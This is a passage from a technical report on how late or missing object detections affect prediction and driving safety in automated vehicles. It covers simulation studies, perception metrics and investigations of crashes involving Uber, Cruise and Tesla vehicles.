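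In the simulated lane change, however, slower detection kept the car from finishing the 60-metre route. With eight other vehicles on the road, Autoware finished in 30 seconds. With twelve, 23% of frames took longer than 100 milliseconds, the tracker deleted some tracks, and the car stopped indefinitely.

The length of the gaps probably explains much of the difference. In the test on recorded data, the detectors never lost more than two frames in a row. In the simulator, the tracker deleted a track only after more than a second without a detection, or at least ten consecutive missed frames at ten frames per second. A prediction model can lose two recent points and still have several seconds of history, but it has none after the track is deleted.

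The two tests also handled missing frames differently. On recorded data, Pham and colleagues replaced each dropped frame with the values from the frame before, so every object kept its identity and a history that looked complete, and no track could be deleted. Repeating positions severely harmed prediction in Gadzhiev and Morochko's experiment, where it affected at least half of all the points. In the recorded-data test, it affected a much smaller share, and only 18.5% of the cars were moving. Repeating a parked car's position introduces no error, and Pham and colleagues acknowledge that the many stopped cars reduced the deviations they could observe.

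The test on recorded data was also open-loop, whereas in the simulator a poor prediction could trigger a new plan and change the car's path. Replanning also required a lot of computing, which may have slowed the system further.

Pham and colleagues do not report how long the gaps in the simulation were or how many tracks the system deleted. This leaves part of the explanation unconfirmed, because a 23% share of slow frames would not normally produce such long gaps. If the system lost 23% of its frames at random, the chance of losing any given ten in a row would be about one in 2.4 million. The slow frames must have come in long clusters, as they sometimes did on Pony.ai's test vehicles, or something else must have contributed. For example, the four added vehicles might have blocked the lidar's view of others, although Pham and colleagues found that detection was as accurate as before.

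The paper describes one simulated scenario in detail and says that others ended similarly. It could not include Apollo because there was no compatible simulator. The case shows that slow detection can stop a car by causing histories to be lost, but not how often this would happen on the road. Failing to proceed is a nuisance in most places but dangerous in some, such as on a fast road or at a level crossing.

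### What an average can hide

Prediction matters most for safety in a few moments, such as when a pedestrian steps off the kerb or the car ahead brakes hard. An average over thousands of ordinary scenes gives these moments very little weight. Suppose a model makes 1,000 predictions with an average error of 1 metre. A change to the input makes it fail to predict that five pedestrians will step into the road, which adds 5 metres to each of those errors. The average rises by only 2.5 centimetres, or 2.5%. Gadzhiev and Morochko treated any difference below 5% as practically negligible, which is reasonable for comparing models but would mean disregarding all five failures.

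Their results contain a milder example. At one point per second, using the interpolated network instead of one trained for that rate raised the average error by 11.5%. The error rose by 122% for road users who moved less than a metre during the six seconds, and by 105% for another group, most of whom came to a stop. The two groups make up only 3.4% of the test scenarios, and their errors in metres are probably small, so they barely affect the average. The errors probably rose so much because interpolation turns small measurement errors into a smooth drift, which makes a stationary car seem to creep forward. A planner that expected the car ahead to keep rolling might leave too little room behind it.

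The average also ignores the direction of an error. Predicting a cyclist one metre too far along the bike lane counts the same as predicting the cyclist one metre to the side, out of the automated vehicle's path. The error along the lane would rarely change what the vehicle should do, but the sideways error could lead it to pass much too close.

Best-of-six scoring can hide errors too. If five of a model's predicted paths keep a pedestrian on the pavement and the sixth has them crossing, the model gets a good score when the pedestrian crosses, even if it gave that path a probability of 1%. A planner that gave little weight to such an unlikely path might not slow down.

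Finally, an error score covers only objects that have a prediction. In the Argoverse 2 scenarios that Gadzhiev and Morochko used, the road user being predicted is recorded at all 110 time steps, so it never disappears from view. On the road, a pedestrian whom the detector has never reported has no track and no predicted path, and is therefore left out of the average error.

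## Does added delay make the vehicle drive unsafely?

In simulation, enough added delay makes the vehicle drive unsafely. A delay of 100 milliseconds usually has little effect on a driving model's performance, but a few hundred milliseconds can make it fail on most routes. How much delay the car can tolerate depends on its speed, its controller, and whether it keeps correcting its course while it waits for the next result.

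Most of the evidence comes from closed-loop tests in CARLA, an open-source driving simulator. Many such tests stop the simulated clock while the model computes, which hides its delay. To include the delay, researchers keep the traffic moving while the car repeats its last command. *Software-Hardware Co-optimization for Modular E2E AV Paradigm* (2026) describes a procedure in which a car whose model takes too long skips decisions and holds its steering, throttle and brake constant until the next decision.

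### Failure between 100 and 200 milliseconds

*Multi-Resolution End-to-End Deep Neural Network* tested versions of World on Rails, a model that turns a single camera image and the car's speed directly into steering, throttle and brake commands. The car drove four routes in two simulated towns, once at each of three traffic levels, for a total of 12 runs per combination of version and delay. The busiest level had 20 vehicles and about 27 pedestrians. The paper gives no driving speeds.

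With delays of up to 100 milliseconds, the car completed 92 to 100% of its runs and collided in 0 to 25%, depending on the version. At 200 milliseconds it completed 0 to 8% and collided in 83 to 100%.

One run out of 12 changes the completion rate by about 8 percentage points, so the differences between delays below 100 milliseconds mean little. A car with a true completion rate of only 80% would still have a 27% chance of completing at least 11 of 12 routes. The sharp drop at 200 milliseconds is much too large to be due to chance.

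A vehicle can also complete a route while driving unsafely. At 150 milliseconds, one version finished 11 of its 12 runs but collided in seven. It crossed lane markings an average of 66.5 times per route, compared with 9.8 at 100 milliseconds, which suggests that the car was weaving and not just braking late.

Lowering the image resolution shortens the delay but makes traffic lights harder to recognize. The car ran 42 red lights in 12 runs at three-quarters resolution with a 50-millisecond delay, compared with 14 at full resolution with a 100-millisecond delay.

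### Longer delays on more routes

*SWIFT* describes a larger test of a newer model. The system runs on two GPUs so that planning never has to wait for the slower video model. The video model, a large one, runs on one GPU and updates its representation of the scene once a second, with each update taking 0.94 seconds. A smaller network on the other GPU plans a path ten times a second, using the current images from six cameras and the latest finished update. Each plan takes about 110 milliseconds.

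The test used Bench2Drive, a set of 220 CARLA routes with situations such as merging, overtaking and emergency braking. The car drove every route three times at each delay, which made 660 runs per delay. The driving score, out of 100, combines progress along the route with penalties for collisions and traffic violations. A run is successful only if the car reaches the end in time and without a violation.

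| Added delay | Driving score | Successful runs |
|---|---|---|
| 0 ms | 80.3 | 372 of 660 (56%) |
| 100 ms | 75.6 | 344 of 660 (52%) |
| 500 ms | 50.2 | 110 of 660 (17%) |
| 1,000 ms | 11.3 | 6 of 660 (1%) |

*SWIFT* gives no speeds either, but *Beyond Planning* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports average speeds of 8.6 to 8.7 metres per second (about 31 km/h) for four other configurations on the same routes. At that speed, a car travels about 4.3 metres in 500 milliseconds.

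In the first row, the simulator waits for each decision. The system needs about 110 milliseconds per decision, so the second row is a better estimate of how it would drive. The standard score could be much more misleading for slower models. UniDrive-WM, for example, scored 79.3 on Bench2Drive even though it takes 2.5 seconds per decision.

The added delay made the images older and decisions less frequent. The system started its next decision only when the previous command took effect, so a 500-millisecond delay cut the number of decisions to two per second. Just before the car replaced a command, the images used to choose that command were a second old. With a 1,000-millisecond delay they were two seconds old, and the car had typically travelled 17 metres since the cameras recorded them. The World on Rails test also lengthened the interval between commands, from 100 milliseconds upwards,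 so neither experiment isolates the effect of old images.

### Why a late correction makes the error grow

A delay can make a car weave because each correction responds to an error that has since changed. Suppose a car points 1 degree to the left of its lane, and its controller turns it back at 6 degrees per second for every degree of error. The delay is 100 milliseconds, and the car holds each command for 100 milliseconds.

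The car keeps its heading for the first interval because no correction has arrived yet. It turns 0.6 degrees to the right during the second interval and another 0.6 degrees during the third, because the third interval's command is based on an image taken before the first correction took effect. The car now points 0.2 degrees too far to the right. With a 200-millisecond delay, each command acts for twice as long and turns the car by 1.2 degrees for every degree of error. The table shows the error in degrees after each interval, where a positive number means the car points too far to the left.

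| Intervals | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 ms delay | 1.0 | 0.4 | −0.2 | −0.4 | −0.3 | −0.1 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| 200 ms delay | 1.0 | −0.2 | −1.4 | −1.2 | 0.5 | 1.9 | 1.3 | −1.0 | −2.6 |

With the shorter delay, the car overshoots a little and then settles. With the longer one, each late correction causes a larger error on the other side, which calls for a larger correction. The rule behind the table is:

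```
next error = current error − k·D·(previous error)
```

Here D is the delay and k is the strength of the correction, 6 per second in this example. The swings grow whenever k·D is greater than 1, which happens at delays above 167 milliseconds. I.e. a car just below that limit still recovers, while one just above it eventually leaves its lane, which would explain why driving can fail so abruptly. (The value of k puts the limit near the one for World on Rails, so the example illustrates the mechanism and does not predict the result.)

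The same steering angle turns a faster car more quickly, so k rises with speed. At twice the speed, the limit would fall to 83 milliseconds unless the controller steered more gently. The limit also depends on how often the car updates its commands. If the controller adjusted the steering continuously, using images that were equally late, the limit would be π/(2k), or 262 milliseconds.

Similarly, a car that reacts late to a shrinking gap to the car ahead has to brake harder, and it may keep braking after the gap has opened again.

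### Old images and held commands

Wang and colleagues came closer to separating the effects of stale perception from those of late control. Their system, DIVA, has a small control network that can run 20 times a second while perception runs more slowly. They tested it on 52 of the harder Bench2Drive routes, with 0.1 seconds of latency and fewer perception updates.

The driving score barely changed when the control network kept running at its full rate, using the car's current speed and rate of turn and shifting the last planned path to allow for the car's movement. When the car instead held each command until the next perception result, the score collapsed at five updates per second. A conventional controller running at the full rate also stayed close to its normal score, so the benefit does not depend on DIVA's particular network.

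This is good evidence that a car can follow its path with slightly old images, but weaker evidence that it can avoid pedestrians. The images were only 0.1 to 0.3 seconds old at five updates per second, and only four of the 52 routes centred on emergency braking. Frequent steering corrections also cannot help the car avoid a person who stepped out after the last image was taken.

In one test, *SWIFT* removed the current camera images, so the car's view of the traffic was between 1.0 and 1.9 seconds old. The car still made ten decisions a second and measured its own speed. Its driving score fell by 10.8 points, compared with 69 points when commands arrived a second late. However, its success rate fell from 88% to 62% on emergency-braking routes, and from 60% to 40% on routes where it had to give way. Part of this loss may have come from removing an input the network had learned to use. Even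 so, old images seem to do most of their harm when the car suddenly has to respond to another road user, and an average over all routes understates that harm.

### Why the two tests give different limits

World on Rails failed almost completely at 200 milliseconds of added delay, while SWIFT still succeeded on 17% of runs at 500. The gap may be smaller than it looks, because the SWIFT test has no results between 100 and 500 milliseconds, and SWIFT's performance could have started to drop sharply at 200.

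The two tests also count success differently. The World on Rails figure includes runs with collisions. One version finished 11 of 12 runs at 150 milliseconds, but at most five of those could count as successes under Bench2Drive's stricter rule. But Bench2Drive's routes are harder, and SWIFT failed on 44% of them without added delay.

SWIFT seems to tolerate more delay than World on Rails. Its success rate with a 500-millisecond delay under the strict rule was higher than that of World on Rails with a 200-millisecond delay under the lenient one. This may be because SWIFT plans a path four seconds ahead and uses several seconds of past images, while World on Rails picks an immediate command from one image. SWIFT's controller may also steer more gently. Neither experiment tests these explanations, and without the speeds we cannot tell how far either car travelled during the delay.

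For these reasons, neither 150 nor 500 milliseconds can serve as a general limit. Even for a single system, the longest tolerable delay ranged from 160 to 622 milliseconds across *COLA*'s four scenes. A developer would have to measure the limit for each vehicle at the speeds and in the situations it is meant to handle.

### Crashing, freezing and needless braking

A driving score combines into one number collisions and excessive caution, where the car stops in traffic or never finishes its route. Holding an old command can cause either failure, depending on whether the car was accelerating or braking at the time. The published SWIFT scores under delay do not separate the two.

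A driving score can fall for different reasons. When Wang and colleagues trained a version of DIVA with a coarse time step of 0.25 seconds, its score on the 52 routes fell from 69.3 to 48.5. Collisions were not the main reason for the drop. The car completed only 65% of the average route, down from 92%, and ran out of time three times as often. Pham and colleagues' simulated Autoware car also failed without crashing when it stopped during a lane change and never moved again.

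Needless braking can cause a rear-end collision. *Check Your Blind Spots* (Pham Cong, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) counted it separately in a test of camera resolution in the CARLA simulator. The car drove 155 routes three times each, and a simple controller used the detections to decide whether to keep its speed, slow down or brake hard.

| Image width | Required braking missed, per run | Needless hard braking, per run | Runs with a preventable collision |
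|---|---|---|---|
| 320 pixels | 0.44 | 4.25 | 1.5% |
| 512 pixels | 0.35 | 3.90 | 1.7% |
| 960 pixels | 0.33 | 3.97 | 1.1% |
| 320 pixels, with selected areas rechecked | 0.28 | 3.07 | 0.4% |

Needless hard braking was about ten times as common as missed braking. With larger images, the car missed fewer hazards but braked needlessly almost as often. Collisions were so rare (between two and eight in 465 runs) that collision counts alone could hardly have been used to distinguish the settings.

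The last row is Pham Cong and colleagues' own method. It places an imaginary object at various points on the road and checks whether the planner would then change its action. The detector rechecks only the detections that led to the current action and the areas where an object would change it.

### Scoring an error by its effect on the plan

The same idea can be used to score detectors. Standard accuracy measures count errors regardless of what the car is about to do. Philion, Kar and Fidler (2020), in *Learning to Evaluate Perception Models Using Planner-Centric Metrics*, give the example of two detectors that each report a nonexistent object. The first always places it directly in front of the car, and the second always places it 30 metres behind. Both get roughly the same accuracy score, but only the first would make the car brake.

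Their measure, PKL, uses a neural network that has learned from recorded drives to predict where a car will go over the next four seconds. It runs once with the true objects and once with the detected ones. For each future moment, it gives a probability for every position x the car might occupy, and PKL measures how far the two sets of probabilities differ:

```
PKL = sum over future moments and positions x of
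      p_true(x) · ln( p_true(x) / p_detected(x) )
```

To simplify, suppose there is one future moment and the car can only stop or continue. With every object present, the network gives stopping a probability of 90%. If the detector misses a pedestrian ahead, that probability falls to 20%, and PKL is 0.9·ln(0.9/0.2) + 0.1·ln(0.1/0.8), or about 1.15. If it misses a parked car behind, the probability of stopping might fall only to 88%, which gives a PKL of about 0.002. Both errors miss one object, but PKL is several hundred times larger for the pedestrian.

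When Philion and colleagues showed people scenes in which PKL and standard measures disagreed, they agreed with PKL 79% of the time. *The efficacy of Neural Planning Metrics* (2020) found that PKL broadly agreed with standard accuracy across whole datasets but differed from it at intersections, in dense traffic and at high speed. For one detector, PKL fell from an average of 0.77 to 0.13 when the car was standing still, although the detector was nearly as accurate as usual. The study also notes that the network is not given the car's route, so it may not predict which way the car will turn.

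PKL can miss an error that makes a plan riskier without changing it much. *Transcendental Idealism of Planner* (2023) therefore considers both the planner's final choice and the costs it assigns to its options. In one of its examples, false objects near the car hardly changed the path but greatly changed those costs.

Other measures estimate the danger without running a planner. *A Comprehensive Safety Metric to Evaluate Perception in Autonomous Systems* (Volk, Gamerdinger and colleagues, 2020) predicts whether an undetected object will come within the safe distance set by Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, then estimates how severe a collision would be. It also accounts for detection time. A missed object that would probably lead to a death gets a factor of 0, and one that would cause minor injuries gets 0.75. *Effort-Based Criticality Metrics for Evaluating 3D Perception Errors in Autonomous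 Driving* (2026) scores an error by how hard the car would have to brake or steer to avoid a collision.

Correcting a detection error can make the car's decision worse. *The Decision Value of Perception Compute* (Pham Cong and Luong, 2026) describes two recorded scenes in which a detector misses a bus at low resolution and finds it at high resolution. In one scene, the bus is in the car's path and the car correctly slows down. In the other, the bus is off to the side, but the software places it in the car's path and the car brakes hard unnecessarily. Higher resolution changed the quality of the braking decision in 273 of 3,376 frames. Across all the paper's tests, between 34% and 62% of the changes that affected the decision's score made it worse.

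All these measures score recorded moments one at a time. In a closed loop, the car may recover from a bad plan a tenth of a second later, or it may repeat the same mistake in every frame until it crashes.

### Removing detections in a closed loop

Researchers can test this by deleting detections while a simulated car drives. Ganiuly, Bolatbek and Smaiyl (2025) did so in *Failure Analysis of Safety Controllers in Autonomous Vehicles Under Object-Based LiDAR Attacks* to study attacks that make objects vanish from lidar detections. They tested an adaptive cruise control, which keeps a set distance from the car ahead, and an automatic emergency brake, which brakes when a collision is 1.2 seconds away at the current closing speed.

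Without added errors, the automated car had no collisions in highway driving. When the car ahead disappeared from the detections for more than 0.4 seconds, the automated car crashed in 27.3% of highway runs. Braking began 0.6 seconds late on average. The crashes happened after the car ahead had reappeared, because the controller treated it as a new object. In stop-and-go traffic, collisions were less frequent, but the gap to the car ahead fell below one metre in 34.6% of runs, compared with 2.3% without added errors.

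The crash rate depends heavily on how late this emergency brake acts. If the gap is closing at 10 metres per second and the car brakes at 6 m/s², it must start braking at least 0.83 seconds before the collision would occur. A brake that acts 1.2 seconds before has 0.37 seconds to spare, so an added delay of 0.6 seconds causes a crash. A controller that started to slow down earlier might have avoided a crash despite the same dropout.

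The researchers also added false objects, which triggered emergency braking in 41.8% of highway runs. In nearly three-quarters of those cases, the false object lasted less than 0.3 seconds. Waiting 0.3 seconds before braking would have avoided most of these events but also delayed the response to every real hazard that appeared suddenly.

This is the most direct closed-loop evidence on dropouts here, but it is limited. Both controllers follow simple rules, the description of the test platform does not name the simulator, and the dropouts imitate deliberate attacks. The results show that a dropout of about half a second can cause a crash, but not how often ordinary detection failures would. The errors in the CARLA test by Pham Cong and colleagues are more natural because they come from a real detector, but the test compares image resolutions and does not vary dropout length.

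Researchers can run many more tests with the same resources if they replace the detector with a perception error model, a statistical model of the mistakes it makes. *Control Analysis and Design for Autonomous Vehicles Subject to Imperfect AI-Based Perception* (2025) cites work that used such models to estimate how often an emergency brake would fail. According to that work, realistic images may be unnecessary if the model reproduces the important features of the errors. For dropouts, one such feature is how misses cluster. A model that matched only the average miss rate and spread the misses at random would produce far too few half-second dropouts and could greatly underestimate the number of crashes.

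## What have crash and defect investigations found?

Slow computing was not the main problem in the crashes that investigators have described in most detail. An Uber test vehicle detected a pedestrian early enough to stop but kept predicting that she would stay out of its way. A Cruise robotaxi ran into a bus whose rear was in full view because its software relied on a prediction about the bus's hidden front. Some Tesla crashes in glare, fog and dust look more like ordinary detection failures, although the public records contain much less detail about them.

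### The Tempe crash, second by second

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an automated test vehicle hit and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, away from any crosswalk. The vehicle, a Volvo SUV converted by Uber, had been driving itself at about 45 mph. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents in the United States, reconstructed the crash from the SUV's data in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

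The SUV's radar first detected her 5.6 seconds before impact, when she was about 107 metres away. Nothing blocked the view, and the system reported no sensor faults.

| Time before impact | Label | Predicted path | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 s | Vehicle | None | None |
| 5.2 s | Other (unknown object) | Static | None |
| 4.2 s | Vehicle | Static | None |
| 3.9 s | Vehicle | Along the lane to the SUV's left | None |
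| 3.8 to 2.7 s | Switches between vehicle and other | Switches between static and along the left lane | None |
| 2.6 s | Bicycle | Static | None |
| 2.5 s | Bicycle | Along the left lane | None |
| 1.5 s | Other | Static, partly in the SUV's lane | Plans to steer around her |
| 1.2 s | Bicycle | In the SUV's lane | Recognizes an emergency, suppresses braking |
| 0.2 s | Bicycle | In the SUV's lane | Sounds an alert, plans a gradual slowdown |

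Each change of label affected prediction much as deleting her track would have. The software kept detecting her, but after every change it ignored her earlier positions. It then could not estimate her velocity, so it usually predicted that she would stay where she was. It treated anything labelled "other" as stationary, regardless of earlier positions.

A short history of her positions would have been enough to show that she was crossing. Judging by the lane widths in the NTSB report, she walked about 9 metres in the 5.6 seconds, at a fairly steady 1.6 metres per second. If the software had kept one second of her positions, at ten per second, each with a typical error of 0.2 metres, a straight line through them would have given her speed to within about 0.2 metres per second. Extending that line over the remaining 4.6 seconds would typically have placed her within about a metre of the point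 of impact.

Lost history explains only part of the wrong prediction. The software also assigned many objects a goal based on their label and lane, and it predicted that a vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane would travel along that lane. It could predict that a pedestrian would cross away from a crosswalk, but only from the person's measured velocity and only while the label stayed "pedestrian". It never labeled her a pedestrian. Her label stayed "bicycle" from 2.6 to 1.5 seconds before impact, so by the end of that period the software had about a second of history. It still predicted that she would travel along the left lane, although she was walking across it. Keeping her full history would have helped only if the software had also given her actual movement more weight than the assumed goal.

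A test that checked only whether the system had reported an object at her position could have counted this encounter as a success, because there was no missed detection or dropout in the usual sense.

### When the braking had to start

The software recognized the emergency 1.2 seconds before impact, when the SUV was travelling at 43 mph, or 19.3 m/s. Uber had limited automatic braking to 7 m/s². The stopping-distance formula gives:

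```
braking distance        = 19.3² / (2 × 7) ≈ 26.6 m
time to cover it at
the current speed       = 26.6 / 19.3     ≈ 1.4 s
```

To stop before reaching her, the SUV had to start braking about 1.4 seconds before impact, so the software recognized the emergency about 0.2 seconds too late. This calculation assumes that the brakes reach full force immediately. But Uber limited the increase in braking to 5 m/s² per second, so reaching full force took 1.4 seconds. With that limit, the SUV needed about 40 metres to stop and had to start braking roughly two seconds before impact, when the software was still predicting that the "bicycle" would stay in the next lane.

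Once it detected the emergency, the software suppressed braking for one second. Uber had added this pause because it was worried about false alarms, and the pause gave the software time to check the hazard and the human operator time to take over. After that second, the software could brake at the maximum permitted rate only if doing so would still prevent the collision. Braking that hard could no longer prevent it, so the software planned a gradual slowdown. The SUV was travelling at 39 mph when it hit her.

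How much difference the suppressed second made depends on the other limits. Going by the recorded speeds, the SUV was about 22 metres from her when the software recognized the emergency. If it had started braking immediately, but with the slow build-up, it would have hit her at roughly 30 to 35 mph. With full permitted braking at once, the impact speed would have been about 17 mph. (Both figures assume that she was still in its path when it arrived.)

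Recognizing the danger a second earlier would have made more difference than removing the pause. If the SUV had started braking 2.2 seconds before impact, it could barely have stopped without exceeding either of Uber's braking limits. The software would not have suppressed that braking, because the pause applied only when avoiding a collision required exceeding one of the limits.

### The operator and the missing safeguards

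The NTSB named the human operator's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause. She was streaming a television show on her phone and looked down from about six seconds to one second before impact. She began to steer 0.02 seconds before the SUV hit the pedestrian.

An attentive operator could probably have prevented the crash. The SUV came out of a bend 3.9 seconds before impact, and the NTSB estimated that a driver who braked fully within the next 1.9 seconds would have stopped in time. That estimate looks cautious because it subtracts the car's full stopping time from the 3.9 seconds, even though a braking car also takes longer to reach the pedestrian. By the stopping-distance formula, the driver had about 2.7 seconds, which is more than the 2.2 seconds a typical driver needs to reach maximum braking, according to figures that Lin and colleagues cite.

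Uber's design depended on the operator but gave her little help. The system gave no alert when the software began to suppress braking, and sounded one only 0.2 seconds before impact. About five months before the crash, Uber had reduced the crew of each test vehicle from two people to one. The company rarely reviewed the video from its in-car cameras, which could have shown operators using their phones. The NTSB listed Uber's poor risk assessment and ineffective oversight of operators among the contributing factors. It also listed the pedestrian's decision to cross there, possibly while impaired by drugs, and weak oversight by the state of Arizona.

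The Volvo had its own collision warning and automatic emergency braking, which Uber switched off whenever its software was driving. The two systems' radars could interfere with each other, and the brakes had no rule for choosing between conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated the crash with 20 variations of the pedestrian's movement. Its emergency brake, acting 1.4 seconds before impact, avoided her in 17 of them and reduced the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three. In those 17, the SUV did not have to stop completely because braking delayed it long enough for her to walk clear. The simulation assumed ideal sensors, but a test-track re-creation by Thatcham Research found that the standard car either avoided a dummy or slowed considerably before hitting it.

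When Uber resumed testing in December 2018, it kept the Volvo systems on and put two people in each vehicle. Its software now kept an object's past positions when the object's label changed, and could predict that a pedestrian would cross away from a crosswalk. Uber removed the one-second pause, allowed emergency braking even when it could only make a collision less severe, and let braking build up four times as fast. It also limited its tests to 25 mph.

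Uber simulated the crash with its September 2018 software. In the simulation, that version labelled the pedestrian correctly 4.5 seconds before the original impact and began braking more than 4 seconds before it, which prevented the collision. The simulation was Uber's own, and it does not show how much the retained history contributed, because the new software also identified her correctly.

### The hidden front of a bus

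On 23 March 2023, a driverless car operated by Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi company, ran into the back of an articulated bus (one with two sections connected by a flexible joint) in San Francisco. The car hit the bus at about 10 mph, according to The Robot Report. The crash injured nobody and moderately damaged the car, Claims Journal (2023) reported.

Cruise recalled the software in 300 vehicles and described the fault in a filing with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator. According to Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023), the car first detected both sections of the bus as it pulled out of a stop ahead. The rear section then blocked the car's view of the front section, and shortly afterwards the bus slowed down. The software assumed that the hidden front section was still moving forward and that the rear would follow it, so the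 car started to brake too late.

The software had extrapolated the front section's motion while it was out of view, much as a tracker coasts a track, so its prediction did not include the braking that followed. Unusually, the car did not need this prediction. The rear section was directly ahead of it, and a rear section that is slowing down is good evidence that the front is slowing too. Instead, the software used the predicted motion of the front section, which it could no longer detect, to infer the motion of the rear section, which it could still detect. Had it treated the rear section as a separate vehicle, it would probably have started braking sooner.

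The fault had been in the software since 12 January 2023, and Cruise knew of no other collision that the fault had caused. Two days after the crash, the company installed an update that it said would prevent a repeat, but the filing does not describe what the update changed.

In an earlier recall filing, Cruise described a wrong prediction but did not mention anything being hidden from view. The software expected a speeding vehicle to turn right because it was in a right-turn lane, so the robotaxi stopped to leave it room. Cruise called that prediction reasonable and argued that stopping was the less dangerous of two options. As in Tempe, the software predicted a road user's path partly from the lane the road user was in.

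### Tesla's cameras in glare, fog and dust

Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, is a driver-assistance system that can steer, accelerate and brake, but a human driver must supervise it and remains responsible for the car. It detects other road users with cameras alone, so it has no radar or lidar to rely on when low sun or dust affects the images.

In October 2024, NHTSA opened an investigation after four crashes in which a Tesla had entered an area of poor visibility with FSD engaged. One of the crashes killed a pedestrian (NHTSA, *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions*, 2024). By March 2026 the agency had identified nine such crashes, with no further deaths. It then upgraded the case to an engineering analysis covering about 3.2 million vehicles (NHTSA, *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions*, 2026). Electrek (2026) describes this as the last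 stage before the agency closes a case or presses for a recall.

The investigation centres on the software that should recognize when the camera images are no longer good enough and warn the driver. In the crashes NHTSA reviewed, this software failed to detect common conditions that impaired the cameras, or gave no alert until immediately before the crash. An alert that late is of little use, because a car at 40 mph travels 39 metres in the 2.2 seconds a typical driver needs to reach maximum braking.

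Tesla's answers to NHTSA revealed further crashes in similar conditions, in which the warning was again late or missing. In each, FSD had either lost track of a vehicle ahead in its path or never detected it. NHTSA does not say how many crashes there were or how many were of each kind. The difference matters because prediction could have helped only with vehicles that FSD had already detected. The agency is also examining six more recent incidents that may be related.

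Tesla began to develop an update to the warning software on 28 June 2024, the day after it reported the fatal crash, which had happened seven months earlier. Tesla concluded from its own analysis that the update might have affected three of the nine crashes if it had been installed. According to NHTSA, Tesla has also said publicly that a technique called "direct photon counting" eliminates the loss of camera performance in glare. As of March 2026, the agency did not know when the warning update had been deployed or which cars had it.

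Tesla states on its website that FSD requires active supervision and does not make the car autonomous. NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), a letter dated 2 July, contrasts this with other public statements, such as Elon Musk's claim that "Tesla FSD can operate in all conditions". It asks Tesla whether each statement matches what the system can do. The letter also suggests that drivers in the nine crashes may not have known that FSD had reached its limits or that they had to intervene.

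Much of the letter is about timing. NHTSA asks how long FSD takes to recognize poor visibility after it comes into view, how long it then takes to alert the driver, and how long after the alert it disengages. It also asks how far away the cameras can detect an object in clear conditions, fog, smoke and glare. With Tesla's answers and the car's speed, an engineer could calculate whether a driver has time to respond in a range of conditions, whereas the Tempe report allows this calculation for only one crash.

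NHTSA also asked what testing supported Tesla's 2024 decision to change the "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and remove its chime. It requested everything related to an internal Tesla document titled "Radar Saves Us", which it considers relevant to the limits of a camera-only system.

Tesla had until 12 August to respond. On 6 August, NHTSA (2026) extended the deadline to 23 September for one question, which asked how Tesla had reduced false detections and needless braking in poor visibility and what trade-offs it had made to do so. This extension appears to be the latest official step on the public record. The investigation is still open, and NHTSA has not published a finding that FSD is defective or that it caused the nine crashes.

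### Why the cases do not give a crash rate

Nine crashes among 3.2 million vehicles is a poor measure of risk without knowing how often those cars drove with FSD engaged in fog or glare, or how often human drivers crash in the same conditions. NHTSA has asked Tesla for the miles driven each month in each driving mode. Those figures would help show how much FSD was used, but they would still combine miles driven in clear and poor visibility.

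The number of crashes is uncertain too. Tesla told NHTSA that limits in its internal data and labelling kept it from consistently identifying all relevant crashes, and NHTSA believes this may have led to under-reporting. Outsiders cannot easily check the number. Tesla asked for confidential treatment of its entire response to one set of follow-up questions, so there is no public version, according to NHTSA's *Notice of Confidential Response to Follow Up Email of 7/1/2025* (2025).

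*Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes* (Hill and Parkinson, 2026) describes the same difficulty with federal crash records, where redactions limit what the public can learn. A report that a system was engaged does not establish whether it failed, or whether it detected the other road user late, lost them or never detected them.

### Waymo's fleet average

Waymo's results are much more favourable to automated driving. Fortune reported in November 2026 that Waymo's cars were involved in 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers, according to the company's analysis of more than 270 million driverless miles through June 2026. The result reflects how the whole vehicle performs on real roads, including when it misses someone for a few frames and recovers. Crash investigations leave out those cases because no crash occurred. The comparison is Waymo's own, and it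 depends on how well the human benchmark matches the roads and conditions in which its cars drive.

A serious weakness in rare conditions can have little effect on a fleet's overall crash rate. Suppose a fleet drives 1% of its miles in fog and crashes ten times as often per mile there as in other conditions. Its overall crash rate would be only 9% higher than if fog made no difference. If it would otherwise have 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers, it would still have about 80% fewer.

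Even a very large number of miles provides little information about the rarest failures. If a fleet drove 270 million miles without a particular kind of crash, the true rate could still be as high as about one per 90 million miles, at 95% confidence. This estimate assumes that the software stayed the same throughout. The fault in Cruise's bus prediction came with one software release, so miles driven on earlier versions would not have revealed it.

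A low crash rate does not show that prediction made up for missing detections. The cars might have had few long gaps in detection, they might have driven slowly enough to stop anyway, or other drivers might have avoided the collision. To tell these explanations apart, an analyst would need to know how long each gap lasted and how the vehicle responded, including in encounters that ended safely.

Uber's record before Tempe shows that a crash count can reveal little about such a fault. Its test vehicles had driven the 11-mile route about 50,000 times, or more than half a million miles. The NTSB counted 37 earlier crashes and incidents in automated mode across all of Uber's test locations since September 2016. In 33 of them, another vehicle hit the test vehicle. The test vehicle hit something in only two. In one it hit a bent post in a bicycle lane, and in the other it hit a parked car after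 the operator took over to avoid oncoming traffic. None of the 37 involved hitting a pedestrian, even though the software was already discarding an object's history whenever the object's label changed.

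## How can a system be built to tolerate late or missing detections?

Engineers can do a lot about late detections and short histories. Missing detections are harder to tolerate, because most remedies only work if the system has detected the object at least once. The remedies that don't need an earlier detection usually make the car slower or more hesitant.

### Correcting for a known delay

If each measurement includes the time the sensor took it, the software can calculate how old the measurement is and estimate where each object is now. The sensors and computers have to share a clock for this. A 50-millisecond error in a time stamp would misplace a car travelling at 15 m/s by 75 centimetres.

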